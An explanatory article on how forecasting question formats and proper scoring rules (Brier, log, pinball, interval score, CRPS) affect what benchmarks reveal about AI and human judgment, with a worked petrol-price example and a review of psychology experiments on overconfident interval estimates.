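# How question format affects what forecasting tests show about AI judgment

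## Question formats, scoring rules and one forecast scored in every format

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events by weighing evidence, without a fixed statistical model. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how, in the 1970s, meteorologists, economists and psychologists built up a theory for grading such forecasts. Researchers have recently given the same task to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Forecasting is an attractive test because a model cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that falls after the end of its training data, and the outcome eventually becomes known.

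The writer of a forecasting question chooses its granularity, which is how finely it divides the possible outcomes. In the coarsest version of a question about next month's petrol price, the forecaster predicts whether the price will pass $4.10 a gallon. A finer version offers a handful of price ranges. In still finer versions, the forecaster gives an interval that should contain the price, or a probability for every price. The forecaster's grade may well differ between versions even though the actual price is the same, so anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of an AI system's judgment has to know how much of the score comes from the format.

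### The formats, with real questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus used three question formats in the tournament it ran for AI systems between January and April 2026, and its write-up, *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), gives an example of each. Yes/no (binary) questions, which forecasters answer with one probability, made up 56% of the 297 questions that counted. One was whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. It resolved Yes (forecasters say a question "resolves" when its outcome settles it).

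Another 13% were multi-category questions, which had three or more mutually exclusive answers. Forecasters gave each answer a probability, and the probabilities had to sum to one. In one question, they forecast where March 2026 would rank among Marches in the global temperature record of NOAA, the US weather agency: warmest, second or third, fourth to tenth, or outside the top ten. The correct answer was second or third.

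The remaining 31% were numeric. One was about the US average price of regular petrol for April 2026, which resolved at $4.103 a gallon. A forecaster can answer a numeric question in several ways. She can give a single best guess. She can give an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value, as language models do in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) for quantities such as the world's silver supply deficit in 2025 (117.6 million ounces). She can also give a few quantiles, which are values below which stated shares of her probability lie. If her 90% quantile, or p90, is $4.24, she thinks there is a 90% chance of a lower price. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) collects five quantiles, from p10 to p90. Metaculus takes a full-distribution forecast, which gives a probability to every range of values the number could take.

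Asking whether a number will be above a threshold turns any numeric question into a yes/no question. Interactive Brokers (2026), a brokerage, described real-money contracts on the US petrol price at several thresholds. On the morning of 20 April 2026, the best bid for "yes" was $0.92 at the $3.90 threshold and $0.75 at the $4.00 threshold. Read as probabilities, those bids imply about a 17% chance of a price between $3.90 and $4.00, so yes/no contracts at several thresholds give points on one probability distribution. Several thresholds also divide the possible answers into ordered categories. For example, Good Judgment Open's *What will be the national average price of a gallon of gasoline* (2025) offered twelve ranges for the price on 22 May 2026, most of them 25 cents wide.

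A full distribution for a number contains the answer to every threshold, category and interval question about it, but one of those answers is not enough to recover the distribution. For example, a forecaster who gives a 37% chance of more than $4.10 hasn't said how likely she thinks more than $4.50 is.

### Calibration, discrimination, sharpness and overfitting

Question formats differ in which qualities of a forecast they show. One quality is calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Another is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other. In the spring tournament, 33% of the yes/no questions resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 33%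 every time would have had perfect calibration and no discrimination.

Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast distribution is. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the events. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard treatment of the subject, makes this distinction and argues that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. Giving intervals or distributions that are too narrow is called overprecision, and it makes forecasts sharper but less well calibrated.

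Overfitting to detail is a looser notion. In statistics, a model overfits when it fits chance features of its data. A forecaster does something similar when she gives a question's specifics, its answer grid or a recent trend more weight than they deserve as evidence. Merrill and colleagues study one such case, in which a model extends a few weeks of steep growth far into the future. This habit is hard to test for because some formats reward it, some penalize it, and in others it doesn't affect the score.

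### Scoring yes/no and multi-category questions

A score has to use the forecast probability itself, because counting right answers ignores confidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as a yes, though they express very different confidence. The score also has to give forecasters no incentive to report a probability they don't believe.

A simple score can fail the second requirement. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster gives the probability that a fair die will land on six, and her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she states her honest 17%, she averages 0.72. If she states 5%, she averages 0.80, because the die usually doesn't land on six, and she then scores 0.95. The score therefore rewards her for exaggerating. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score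 by reporting what she believes. All the scores that follow are proper except coverage.

The Brier score is the squared gap between probability and outcome. With p for the stated probability, and y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if not,

Brier = (p − y)²

Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a permanent 50% always scores 0.25. For several categories the squared gaps add up, one for each category:

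Brier = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 for the category that came up and 0 for the rest. This version runs from 0 to 2. On a two-way question it gives exactly double the simple version, since it counts the same error once under "yes" and again under "no". Papers use both conventions, and a reader who compares a 0.30 from one with a 0.30 from the other has made a mistake. The sum also takes no account of order. Probability on the range next to the right one earns nothing extra over probability on the range farthest away, a defect that other rules for ordered categories repair.

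The log score looks only at the probability p that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln p

A higher log score is better, and the best possible value is 0. The log score is distinctive in how heavily it penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. By Metaculus's figures, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. If an outcome she put at 0% happens, the penalty is infinite. One snapshot of the crowd's forecast on the Good Judgment Open petrol question shows 49% on $2.75 to $3.00 and 0% on every range from $4.00 up. FRED's *US Regular All Formulations Gas Price (GASREGW)* (2026), a series from the data service of the St. Louis Federal Reserve, puts the average for that May at $4.479. The two sources measure the price slightly differently, but the outcome almost certainly fell in a range where the crowd had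 shown zero. The Brier score for such a miss can't exceed 2, but the log penalty has no limit, which is why Metaculus keeps yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The number of options in a question affects raw log scores. Someone who knows nothing and spreads her probability evenly gets ln ½, or −0.69, on a yes/no question and ln ⅛, or −2.08, on one with eight options, even though she is equally ignorant in both cases. Metaculus rescales its Baseline score so that an even spread earns zero in every format. This removes the difference, but a point on one kind of question still doesn't mean the same as a point on another.

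### Scoring intervals, quantiles and whole distributions

When a quantity can take any value in a continuous range, the probability of any exact value is zero, so the log score uses the probability density at the outcome, which is the height of the forecaster's curve at that point. Density can exceed 1, so the score can be positive. The score also depends on the unit. If a forecast in dollars is restated in cents, its density is 100 times lower and its log score is 4.6 points lower. This doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters on a question as long as they all use the same unit.

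A subtler hazard is that the log score can reward a bot for fitting the answer grid. One tournament question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, on a scale from 0 to 150. The platform at first treated the scale as continuous. Some bot makers noticed that a fractional aircraft was impossible and moved all the probability onto whole numbers, which produced what Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution", a curve made of spikes. If a bot squeezes the probability for each whole number into a strip a tenth of a unit wide, the curve at that number becomes ten times higher and the log score rises by ln 10, or 2.3, with no new knowledge about Airbus. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same problem in a forecasting competition in 2005 and give two cures: score the cumulative distribution, or restrict the question to the values that can occur. Metaculus chose the second and converted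 such questions to discrete ones.

Quantiles have their own score, the pinball loss. If the forecaster states q as her quantile at level τ and the outcome is x, then

Pinball loss = τ(x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − x) if x is below q

Lower scores are better. For a p90, τ is 0.9, so each dollar by which the outcome exceeds the quantile adds 0.9 to the score, and each dollar by which it falls short adds 0.1. Because of this asymmetry, the forecaster does best by setting q where the outcome is nine times as likely to fall below it as above it, which is the definition of a p90.

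With intervals the obvious statistic is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. A set of 90% intervals should cover about 90% of them. As a grade, however, coverage is easy to game: Qin and Andriushchenko note that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity never misses. The interval score adds a charge for width. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

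Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside)

With the score written this way, lower is again better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each dollar by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as twenty dollars of width. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before scoring, because otherwise a question with an answer in the billions would far outweigh one with an answer of three.

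A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery suggests that the combined score is needed because coverage and average width can mislead even when reported side by side. They made 100,000 forecasts of a process whose variability rises and falls, using three methods for producing 95% intervals. All three came within a tenth of a percentage point of 95% coverage. One method looked best on coverage and width because it had the smallest average width, 3.79 compared with 4.00 for intervals from the true distribution. But its average was small because its intervals collapsed towards a single point just when the process was most variable. Its interval score was 10.64, worse than the true distribution's 9.55 (lower is better).

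That leaves the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* traces to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. It grades a whole distribution, and it is the score that connects the numeric formats to the yes/no ones. Take any threshold t. A full distribution implies a probability F(t) that the outcome will be at or below t. Once the outcome x is in, either it was at or below t or it wasn't, so this implied yes/no forecast has an ordinary Brier score, (F(t) − 1{x ≤ t})², where the symbol 1{x ≤ t} stands for 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Now do this for every threshold there is and add up the results:

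CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{x ≤ t})² dt

CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. In effect, the forecaster has answered a yes/no question for every threshold, whether the number will fall at or below it, and CRPS gives each one-dollar range of thresholds equal weight.

Lower is better, and the units are those of the outcome, here dollars. A forecaster who names a single value with total confidence shows why. Her F jumps from 0 to 1 at her guess. At thresholds between the guess and the truth she is completely wrong and scores 1, everywhere else she is right and scores 0, and the integral is just the distance between guess and truth. CRPS therefore extends the familiar absolute error to forecasts that admit uncertainty. One can equally build it from quantiles, as twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ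 Gneiting and Raftery give a closed formula, which with z = (x − μ)/σ comes to

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve.

### What the Brier score is made of

An average Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to pull them apart. Sort the forecasts into bins of similar probability. Let bin k hold nₖ of the N forecasts, with average forecast fₖ, and let oₖ be the share of its events that happened. Write ō for the share that happened overall. Then

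Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is calibration error. The term with the minus sign is discrimination, which grows as actual outcomes differ more between bins. Much of the literature calls it "resolution", a usage unrelated to how a question resolves. The last term is base-rate uncertainty, which forecasters cannot affect. The equation is exact when all forecasts in a bin are identical and a close approximation otherwise.

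Suppose a forecaster answers 80% on fifty questions, of which 35 come true, and 20% on another fifty, of which 15 come true. The forecasts in each group are off by 0.1, so calibration error is 0.1², or 0.01. The groups' rates of 0.7 and 0.3 are each 0.2 from the overall rate of 0.5, so discrimination is 0.2², or 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22, which is also the average squared gap between forecast and outcome across the hundred questions.

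Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, applied this split to language models on 1,499 yes/no questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 0.155, where lower is better. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated, with an error of 0.015 against 0.018, but scored worse overall because it discriminated less, 0.067 against 0.076. Someone who wants the model whose "70%" is closest to meaning 70% would therefore pick the wrong one by Brier score, though the difference in calibration is small.

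The uncertainty term deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it depends on the question writer's choices. About 29% of those questions resolved Yes, so the term was 0.207, larger than any model's final score. If the writer had chosen more extreme thresholds and only 10% had resolved Yes, a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.09, nominally better than every model in the study. Gneiting and Raftery insist that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of situations. Changing a threshold creates a different set, even when the underlying number is the same.

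### Two forecasts of the April petrol price

The petrol question from the spring tournament is a convenient example for comparing these formats and scoring rules because the price was moving fast. In FRED's data, the monthly average was $2.908 in February, $3.638 in March and $4.103 in April. Two hypothetical forecasters each submit a normal distribution. Forecaster A's has a mean of $4.00 and a standard deviation of 4 cents, and Forecaster B's has a mean of $4.05 and a standard deviation of 15 cents. Both guessed too low, but A was much more confident.

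Each distribution implies an answer to every coarser question, so the comparison below holds the two sets of beliefs fixed and varies only the format.

| Format and score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above $3.75?" (yes): probability | over 0.9999 | 0.977 | |
| Brier score | 0.0000 | 0.0005 | A, narrowly |
| "Above $4.10?" (yes): probability | 0.006 | 0.369 | |
| Brier score | 0.988 | 0.398 | B |
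| Four categories cut at $3.90, $4.00, $4.10: probabilities | 0.006, 0.494, 0.494, 0.006 | 0.159, 0.211, 0.261, 0.369 | |
| Brier score (0 to 2) | 1.475 | 0.535 | B |
| Log score | −5.08 | −1.00 | B |
| 10% quantile | $3.949 | $3.858 | |
| Pinball loss | 0.015 | 0.025 | A |
| 90% quantile | $4.051 | $4.242 | |
| Pinball loss | 0.047 | 0.014 | B |
| 90% interval | $3.934 to $4.066 (misses) | $3.803 to $4.297 (covers) | |
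| Interval score | 0.876 | 0.493 | B |
| Full distribution: log score | −1.02 | 0.92 | B |
| CRPS | 0.081 | 0.042 | B |

The bottom line can be checked with the formula. A missed by 10.3 cents, or 2.575 of its standard deviations, so the bracket is 2.014. Multiplying that by A's standard deviation, 0.04, gives 0.081. B missed by 5.3 cents, or only 0.353 of its standard deviations, so the bracket is 0.283. Multiplying that by 0.15 gives 0.042.

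A has the better Brier score at most thresholds, even though B looks like the clear winner. B has the better score only at thresholds between about $3.98, where the two cumulative curves cross, and $4.103, a range of twelve cents. At every threshold below that range, A is closer to certainty that the price will be higher, and at every threshold above it, A is closer to certainty that the price will be lower. A is right in both cases.

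The size of the errors in that strip decides the CRPS. A accumulates 7.9 of its 8.1 cents there, and B only 2.9. Outside the strip, B's vagueness adds about 1.3 cents, while A adds less than 0.2. A question writer who happened to pick "above $3.75?" and "above $4.25?" would find A ahead on both, by less than 0.01 each, and would miss the mistake that dominates every finer comparison. Overprecision noticeably worsens a score only at thresholds where the outcome was really in doubt, and a single threshold may not be one of them.

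The four categories do better, since one of the cuts falls in the strip, but they exaggerate a narrow miss. A put almost all its probability on the two ranges from $3.90 to $4.10. The price landed three tenths of a cent above them, so A's category scores are as bad as if it had missed by a wide margin. The four Monday prices that FRED lists for April were $4.120, $4.123, $4.044 and $4.123, and their mean is $4.1025. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Motor Fuel Prices* (2026), a US government release, rounds the month to $4.10, and "above $4.10?" would strictly have resolved No from that figure. A small difference in price can reverse the result on a threshold question, while a score over the whole scale changes in proportion. If the average had been $4.099, the Brier scores on that question would have been 0.00004 for A and 0.136 for B, reversing which forecast scored better. The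 CRPS would have gone from 0.081 to 0.077 for A and from 0.042 to 0.041 for B.

Even the most detailed format leaves a choice of scoring rule, and proper scoring rules can favour distributions of different widths. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, turned each into a normal distribution, and tested how much to widen the forecasting system's spread, which was too small. CRPS was best when the spread was multiplied by 1.62, and the log score when it was multiplied by 2.41. The log score favours a wider distribution because it has no limit on its penalty for an outcome far out in the tail. Under both rules, a distribution that is exactly right gets the best expected score. When the available forecasts are all somewhat wrong, as they usually are, the choice of rule determines which kind of error is penalised more heavily. That choice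 doesn't change the winner in the petrol example, though it could have on a different day.

One price can't show that B is the better calibrated forecaster. The outcome does count against A, because under A's forecast a miss at least this large should happen only about once in a hundred forecasts. But even a perfectly calibrated A would eventually have a month like this, and B may habitually give distributions that are too wide. If the price had been $4.01, A would have scored better than B, with a CRPS of 0.010 against 0.039. Testing calibration requires many outcomes and a check of where each falls within its forecast. Here, A had put 99.5% of its probability below the actual price and B had put 63.8%. Over a long run of questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentages spread evenly between 0 and 100.

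### How little one yes/no answer reveals

Bosse and colleagues remark that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes outcomes across many questions. To work out how many, suppose the true chance is 70% on every question in a set, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%.

When the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and she loses 0.13. On average she gains 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question. The standard deviation of that gain is 0.092, about nine times as large, and on three questions in ten the worse forecaster simply wins. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual formula gives

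n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660

independent questions. In general, if the true chance is p and the weaker forecaster is off by d, the average gain is d² and its standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)), so the number of questions grows with 1/d². An error of five points instead of ten would take more than 2,600. The 2026 spring tournament had 297 scored questions of all types.

In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (Metaculus Journal, 2023), Nikos Bosse simulated a comparison of this sort between a perfect forecaster and a noisy one. He wrote that even with 100 questions, a real difference could come up as significant less than half the time. One commenter took this as a sign that the difference in skill was small to begin with. That is fair, but benchmarks are often supposed to rank forecasters who differ only slightly. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, for example, were 0.006 apart.

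The yes/no format also takes many questions under the log score, about 690 for the same 70-against-60 contest. A finer question reduces that number by an amount that depends on the error. Suppose the outcomes come from a normal distribution. One forecaster has the distribution right, and the other has the right spread but puts the centre too low, so that a threshold probability of 70% becomes 60%. If their full distributions are scored with the log score, the contest takes about 430 questions instead of 690, a useful but modest improvement.

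Suppose the weaker forecaster instead gets the centre right but the width wrong, with a standard deviation half what it should be. A 90% interval from this distribution covers only 59% of outcomes. By the same rough formula, about 55 questions will expose the error if forecasters give full distributions. On yes/no questions with the threshold at the centre, both forecasters answer 50% every time, so no number of questions can distinguish them.

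These counts assume independent questions. Asking about one month's petrol price at twenty thresholds doesn't produce twenty independent questions, because a single number determines all the answers.

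## Human experiments comparing yes/no judgments with interval estimates

Forecasters A and B in the petrol example each had a complete distribution, so their answers in every format could be calculated from it. People seldom have a distribution in mind. They work out an answer when someone asks, and their answers in two formats may not fit any single distribution. Psychologists call this inconsistency format dependence. Most of the evidence comes from general-knowledge questions about numbers, such as the population of Burma, because researchers can mark the answers immediately.

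### The same knowledge in three formats

Later researchers usually trace the finding to a 1999 paper by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson. The comparison involves three tasks. In the half-range task, a person picks one of two answers and says how sure she is, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. A typical question, from Juslin, Winman and Olsson, is whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. In the full-range task, she reads one statement, such as that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, and gives the probability that it is true, from 0% to 100%. Forecasting tournaments use this yes/no format. In the interval task, she gives the smallest range that she is, say, 90% sure contains Burma's population.

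Overconfidence in this literature means average stated confidence minus the share of answers that were right. For intervals, it is the requested confidence level minus the share of intervals that contain the true value. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, summarise the pattern as almost no overconfidence in the half-range task, a little in the full-range task, and an extreme amount in the interval task. When people give ranges they are 100% sure of, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside. The same people could therefore seem well calibrated or extremely overconfident, depending on which task a psychologist used.

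Researchers found that people's intervals were too narrow before they compared intervals with yes/no judgments. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, describe how Alpert and Raiffa asked people for a lower and an upper quartile for each quantity, which together make a 50% interval. Only about a third of the true values fell inside these intervals. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), calculates how much wider such intervals should be. On a normal curve, a third of the values lie within 0.43 standard deviations of the mean and half lie within 0.67, so the intervals should have been about 1.56 times as wide.

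### Anchoring, noise and small samples

Block and Harper found that people who first wrote down a best guess of their own gave better-calibrated intervals than people who didn't. This contradicts a prediction of anchoring, which psychologists long used to explain narrow intervals. In that explanation, people start from a best guess and move up and down from it until the values begin to look doubtful, but they stop too soon. Making the best guess more prominent should then make the intervals worse.

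Random error could also make people look overprecise when they have no tendency to give narrow intervals. Glaser, Langer and Weber, in *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, describe this challenge, which attributes the standard findings to differences in knowledge plus random error. Suppose half of a person's 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be and the other half are one and a half times as wide, so her average width is right. If her errors follow a normal curve, the narrow intervals cover 59% of the true values and the wide ones 99%. Her overall coverage is only 79%, because narrowing an interval loses more coverage than widening it by the same amount gains.

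Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, separated noise from bias by comparing the actual average distance between people's central estimates and the truth with the average distance implied by their intervals. Random errors in width largely cancel when the implied distances are averaged over many questions, so the two averages should match for someone who is merely noisy. The implied distance was much smaller than the actual one. Noise contributed to the low coverage, but the main cause was that the intervals were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a normal curve, a 90% interval at 40% of its proper width covers about 49% of outcomes, a far larger loss than noise caused in the example above.

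Soll and Klayman also compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. Some people gave the range in one step. Others gave a low number that they thought had a 90% chance of being below the truth, and a high number that they thought had a 90% chance of being above it. Both methods ask for the same interval, but the separate questions modestly reduced overprecision. Soll and Klayman suggest that people search their knowledge twice when they consider each end separately.

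That suggestion fits a third explanation, the naïve sampling model. Hansson and colleagues described it in 2003, and *The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) set it out in full. The model requires no bias in how people handle evidence. To estimate Burma's population, a person recalls that Burma is in Asia and thinks of a few other Asian countries whose populations she knows. She treats those few as representative of all Asian countries. If she remembers four countries, of which one has at most 25 million people and three have at most 60 million, her 50% interval for Burma is 25 to 60 million.

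This procedure gives narrow intervals because a few cases usually spread out less than the whole group does. The effect is easiest to calculate for a 100% interval, which runs from the smallest remembered value to the largest. If she remembers n countries, Burma is one more draw from the same group, so each of the n + 1 countries is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. Burma falls outside the interval whenever it is one of those two, which gives

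Coverage of a "100%" interval = 1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

Coverage is 50% with three remembered countries, 60% with four, and 75% with seven. Hansson and colleagues also got 50% for samples of three when they simulated the process on the populations of 188 countries. For a 50% interval from four cases, they calculated that the reduced spread alone lowers coverage to 39%. The middle of a small sample is also usually off-centre, which lowers coverage further, to 34%.

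The formula also reveals a weakness in the model. People's 100% intervals often contain the true value only 40% of the time, and the formula gives that result only if n is between two and three. Either people rely on very few cases, or something else is also narrowing their intervals.

### Producing an interval and judging one

Soll and Klayman's result counts against noise as the main cause, but it doesn't distinguish anchoring from small samples, since both imply systematically narrow intervals. The naïve sampling model also has a more unusual implication for a second person who sees the interval and judges how likely it is to contain the truth. She recalls a few countries of her own and uses the share that fall inside as her probability. A share from a small sample is imprecise but close to correct on average, so her probability should on average be close to the interval's real coverage,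 even though the person who produced the interval was 90% sure of it. If people simply held beliefs that were too narrow, the second person would be about as overconfident as the first.

Hansson and colleagues tested this on forty undergraduates. Twenty each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of the 50%, 75% and 100% confidence levels. Each of the other twenty then judged how likely one producer's intervals were to contain the true populations. The judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the producers. When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the producers had been. They evidently knew no more about populations than the producers did, and judging 120 intervals hadn't taught them to make wider ones. In two further experiments, reported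 in Winman, Hansson and Juslin's *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged intervals instead of producing them.

The model partly failed to predict the remaining 10 points, which the simulation had put near zero. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the producer and the judge tend to think of the same countries. If both recalled exactly the same ones, the model would imply no gap between the formats. Anchoring can also explain the result if people who have to give a probability start from an even chance and adjust too little. Their probabilities would then be too cautious and their intervals too narrow. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against anchoring than it first appears, and Block and Harper's test is more direct.

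Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) provide better evidence that people judge from small samples. They found that people sometimes guess a value that they demonstrably know, when questioned, is among the least likely to occur. This makes sense if people average a few remembered cases from both ends of a distribution, because the average can fall in a gap in the middle. The paper compared a model in which people draw a few cases at the moment of judgment, limited by short-term memory, with one in which they have already formed a picture of the whole distribution. The first model fitted the data better across four experiments.

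Hansson and colleagues expected experts to be better calibrated than novices because they have more cases to draw on. But McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found the two groups about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, but they were also narrower. This is what one would expect if the limit is short-term memory rather than knowledge, so that experts know more cases but can't hold more of them in mind at once. Because this explanation depends on human memory, it gives no reason to assume that language models' intervals are also overconfident. Researchers have to measure the coverage of those intervals separately.

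All this evidence concerns intervals of 50% or more. In the comments on the LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, its author reports hearing of unpublished results in which people's 20% intervals were too wide. If those results hold up, they count against the naïve sampling model, which predicts that 20% intervals from four cases should contain the truth only about 12% of the time.

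### Why good yes/no answers don't guarantee good intervals

The naïve sampling model shows how one person can do well on yes/no judgments and badly on interval estimates. When a question writer chooses the threshold, errors in the person's sample sometimes raise her probability and sometimes lower it, and over many questions they roughly cancel. When she chooses the ends of an interval herself, she bases them on the same faulty sample. If the sample has too little spread, the interval is too narrow, and if its centre is off, the whole interval shifts away from the truth. Both errors lower coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, so they add up rather than cancel.

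The two formats also test different parts of a distribution. A 90% interval depends on the 5% and 95% quantiles, whereas the threshold in a yes/no question typically lies somewhere in the middle. If the threshold is at the exact centre, the question can't show that a distribution is too narrow if that is its only flaw.

Yes/no judgments may be less well calibrated than they seem, because the overconfidence measure only compares two averages. For example, someone might recall four cases for each question and give the share that fit as her probability, on questions whose true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When all four cases fit, she says 100%, but the event happens 83% of the time. When none fit, she says 0%, but the event happens 17% of the time. Her average answer is 50%, and so is the share of events that happen, so her overconfidence in the full-range task is zero. Murphy's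 decomposition would reveal the calibration error, and so would the half-range task, where she would be 80% confident on average but right 70% of the time. By this calculation, four-case sampling can't be the whole explanation for the near-zero overconfidence that people show in the half-range task.

### Spreading probability over every range

If people judge ranges better than they produce them, a researcher could supply the ranges and build an interval from the answers. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) did this in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, using a method they call Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). A person sees the whole scale divided into bins and gives each bin a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. To get a 90% interval, the researchers start with the most probable bin and add neighbouring bins until their probabilities total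 90%, taking only part of the last bin if necessary.

They compared these intervals with 90% intervals that people gave directly.

| What people estimated | People | Coverage of direct intervals | Coverage of SPIES intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents first won election | 334 | 54% | 77% |

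In Pittsburgh, everyone answered in both formats and also gave 5% and 95% quantiles as separate numbers. The quantile intervals were about as wide on average as the SPIES intervals (33°F versus 32°F), but they contained the true temperature no more often than the direct intervals, which averaged 24°F. A few people gave extremely wide quantile intervals, which raised the average width without improving anyone else's coverage. The extra width seems to have been spread more evenly across people in the SPIES format.

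The gain in coverage came from wider intervals rather than better knowledge, since the midpoints of the SPIES intervals were no closer to the truth in any of the three experiments. For the presidents, SPIES intervals averaged 36 years and direct ones 18. If errors followed a normal curve, doubling every direct interval would have raised coverage from 54% to about 86%, more than SPIES achieved. This comparison is rough because the scale ran only from 1900 to 1999, so the errors can't have been quite normal. But it suggests that Gelman's remedy, multiplying the interval by a constant, is also worth trying for anyone who only wants better coverage.

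The choice of bins also affected the answers. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, and people who saw ten used 4.2. On a scale of the same length, each of the twenty bins is half as wide, so the 6.4 bins covered only about three quarters as many degrees as the 4.2. This resembles partition dependence, in which the way a researcher groups outcomes changes how probable people judge them to be. The length of the scale made no difference when the bins stayed 10°F wide.

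Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that SPIES reduces overconfidence. They argue that people who see a row of bins may feel obliged to assign some probability to each, even to bins they consider impossible, which would widen their intervals without changing their beliefs. To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons asked participants for a best guess, had some of them fill in a distribution, and then measured everyone's confidence in the guess with the same questions.

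In most of the studies where Hu and Simmons could check, the distributions implied wider intervals than people gave directly, as Haran and colleagues had found. But filling in a distribution didn't make people less confident in their best guesses. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Those who filled in a distribution rated their guess 4.3 percentage points more likely to be within five points of the real score than did those who gave neither a distribution nor an interval. In another study, 1,816 participants predicted the share of respondents with certain preferences, such as preferring Thanksgiving to Christmas. Filling in a distribution raised their stated likelihoods by 3.4 points compared with giving an interval, whether they made their best guess before or after. Another study found no effect, but across ten studies filling in a distribution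 usually increased confidence, which Hu and Simmons had not expected. They think that people who allocate probabilities around a guess tend to convince themselves that it was right.

They also failed to replicate a finding that Haran and colleagues had used to argue that SPIES changes how people think. In the presidents experiment, people who had already used SPIES later gave direct intervals that averaged 21 years, compared with 16 years for people who hadn't. Without that carryover, the case for a change in thinking is weak. This may not matter much to someone who just needs intervals that contain the outcome more often, but it matters to someone who reads coverage as a measure of how well people understand the limits of their knowledge, because some of the apparent caution may have come from the bins.

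### From general knowledge to forecasts

Results from general-knowledge questions might not carry over to forecasts. Researchers know the answers to the general-knowledge questions they write and may favor questions with surprising answers, which make people look overconfident. They can't select questions about next month's weather this way because they don't know the answers yet. However, general-knowledge experiments have the advantage that they can use hundreds of unrelated facts, while forecasting experiments often ask many people about the same few events.

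In Haran and colleagues' temperature experiments, direct intervals for future temperatures were too narrow, just as they are for populations and dates. Direct intervals contained the actual temperature 74% of the time in Pittsburgh and 29% in Washington, where only 24 people gave them and 7 were right. But the high temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F on the Pittsburgh days and between 31°F and 40°F on the Washington days. The two percentages therefore reflect two spells of weather as well as two groups of people, and an unusually cold February could have made many reasonable forecasters wrong at once. The comparison between formats is more reliable than either figure, since people in both formats faced the same weather. None of the three experiments paid people according to how good their intervals were, so anyone who preferred to give a narrow range that looked informative lost no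 money by doing so.

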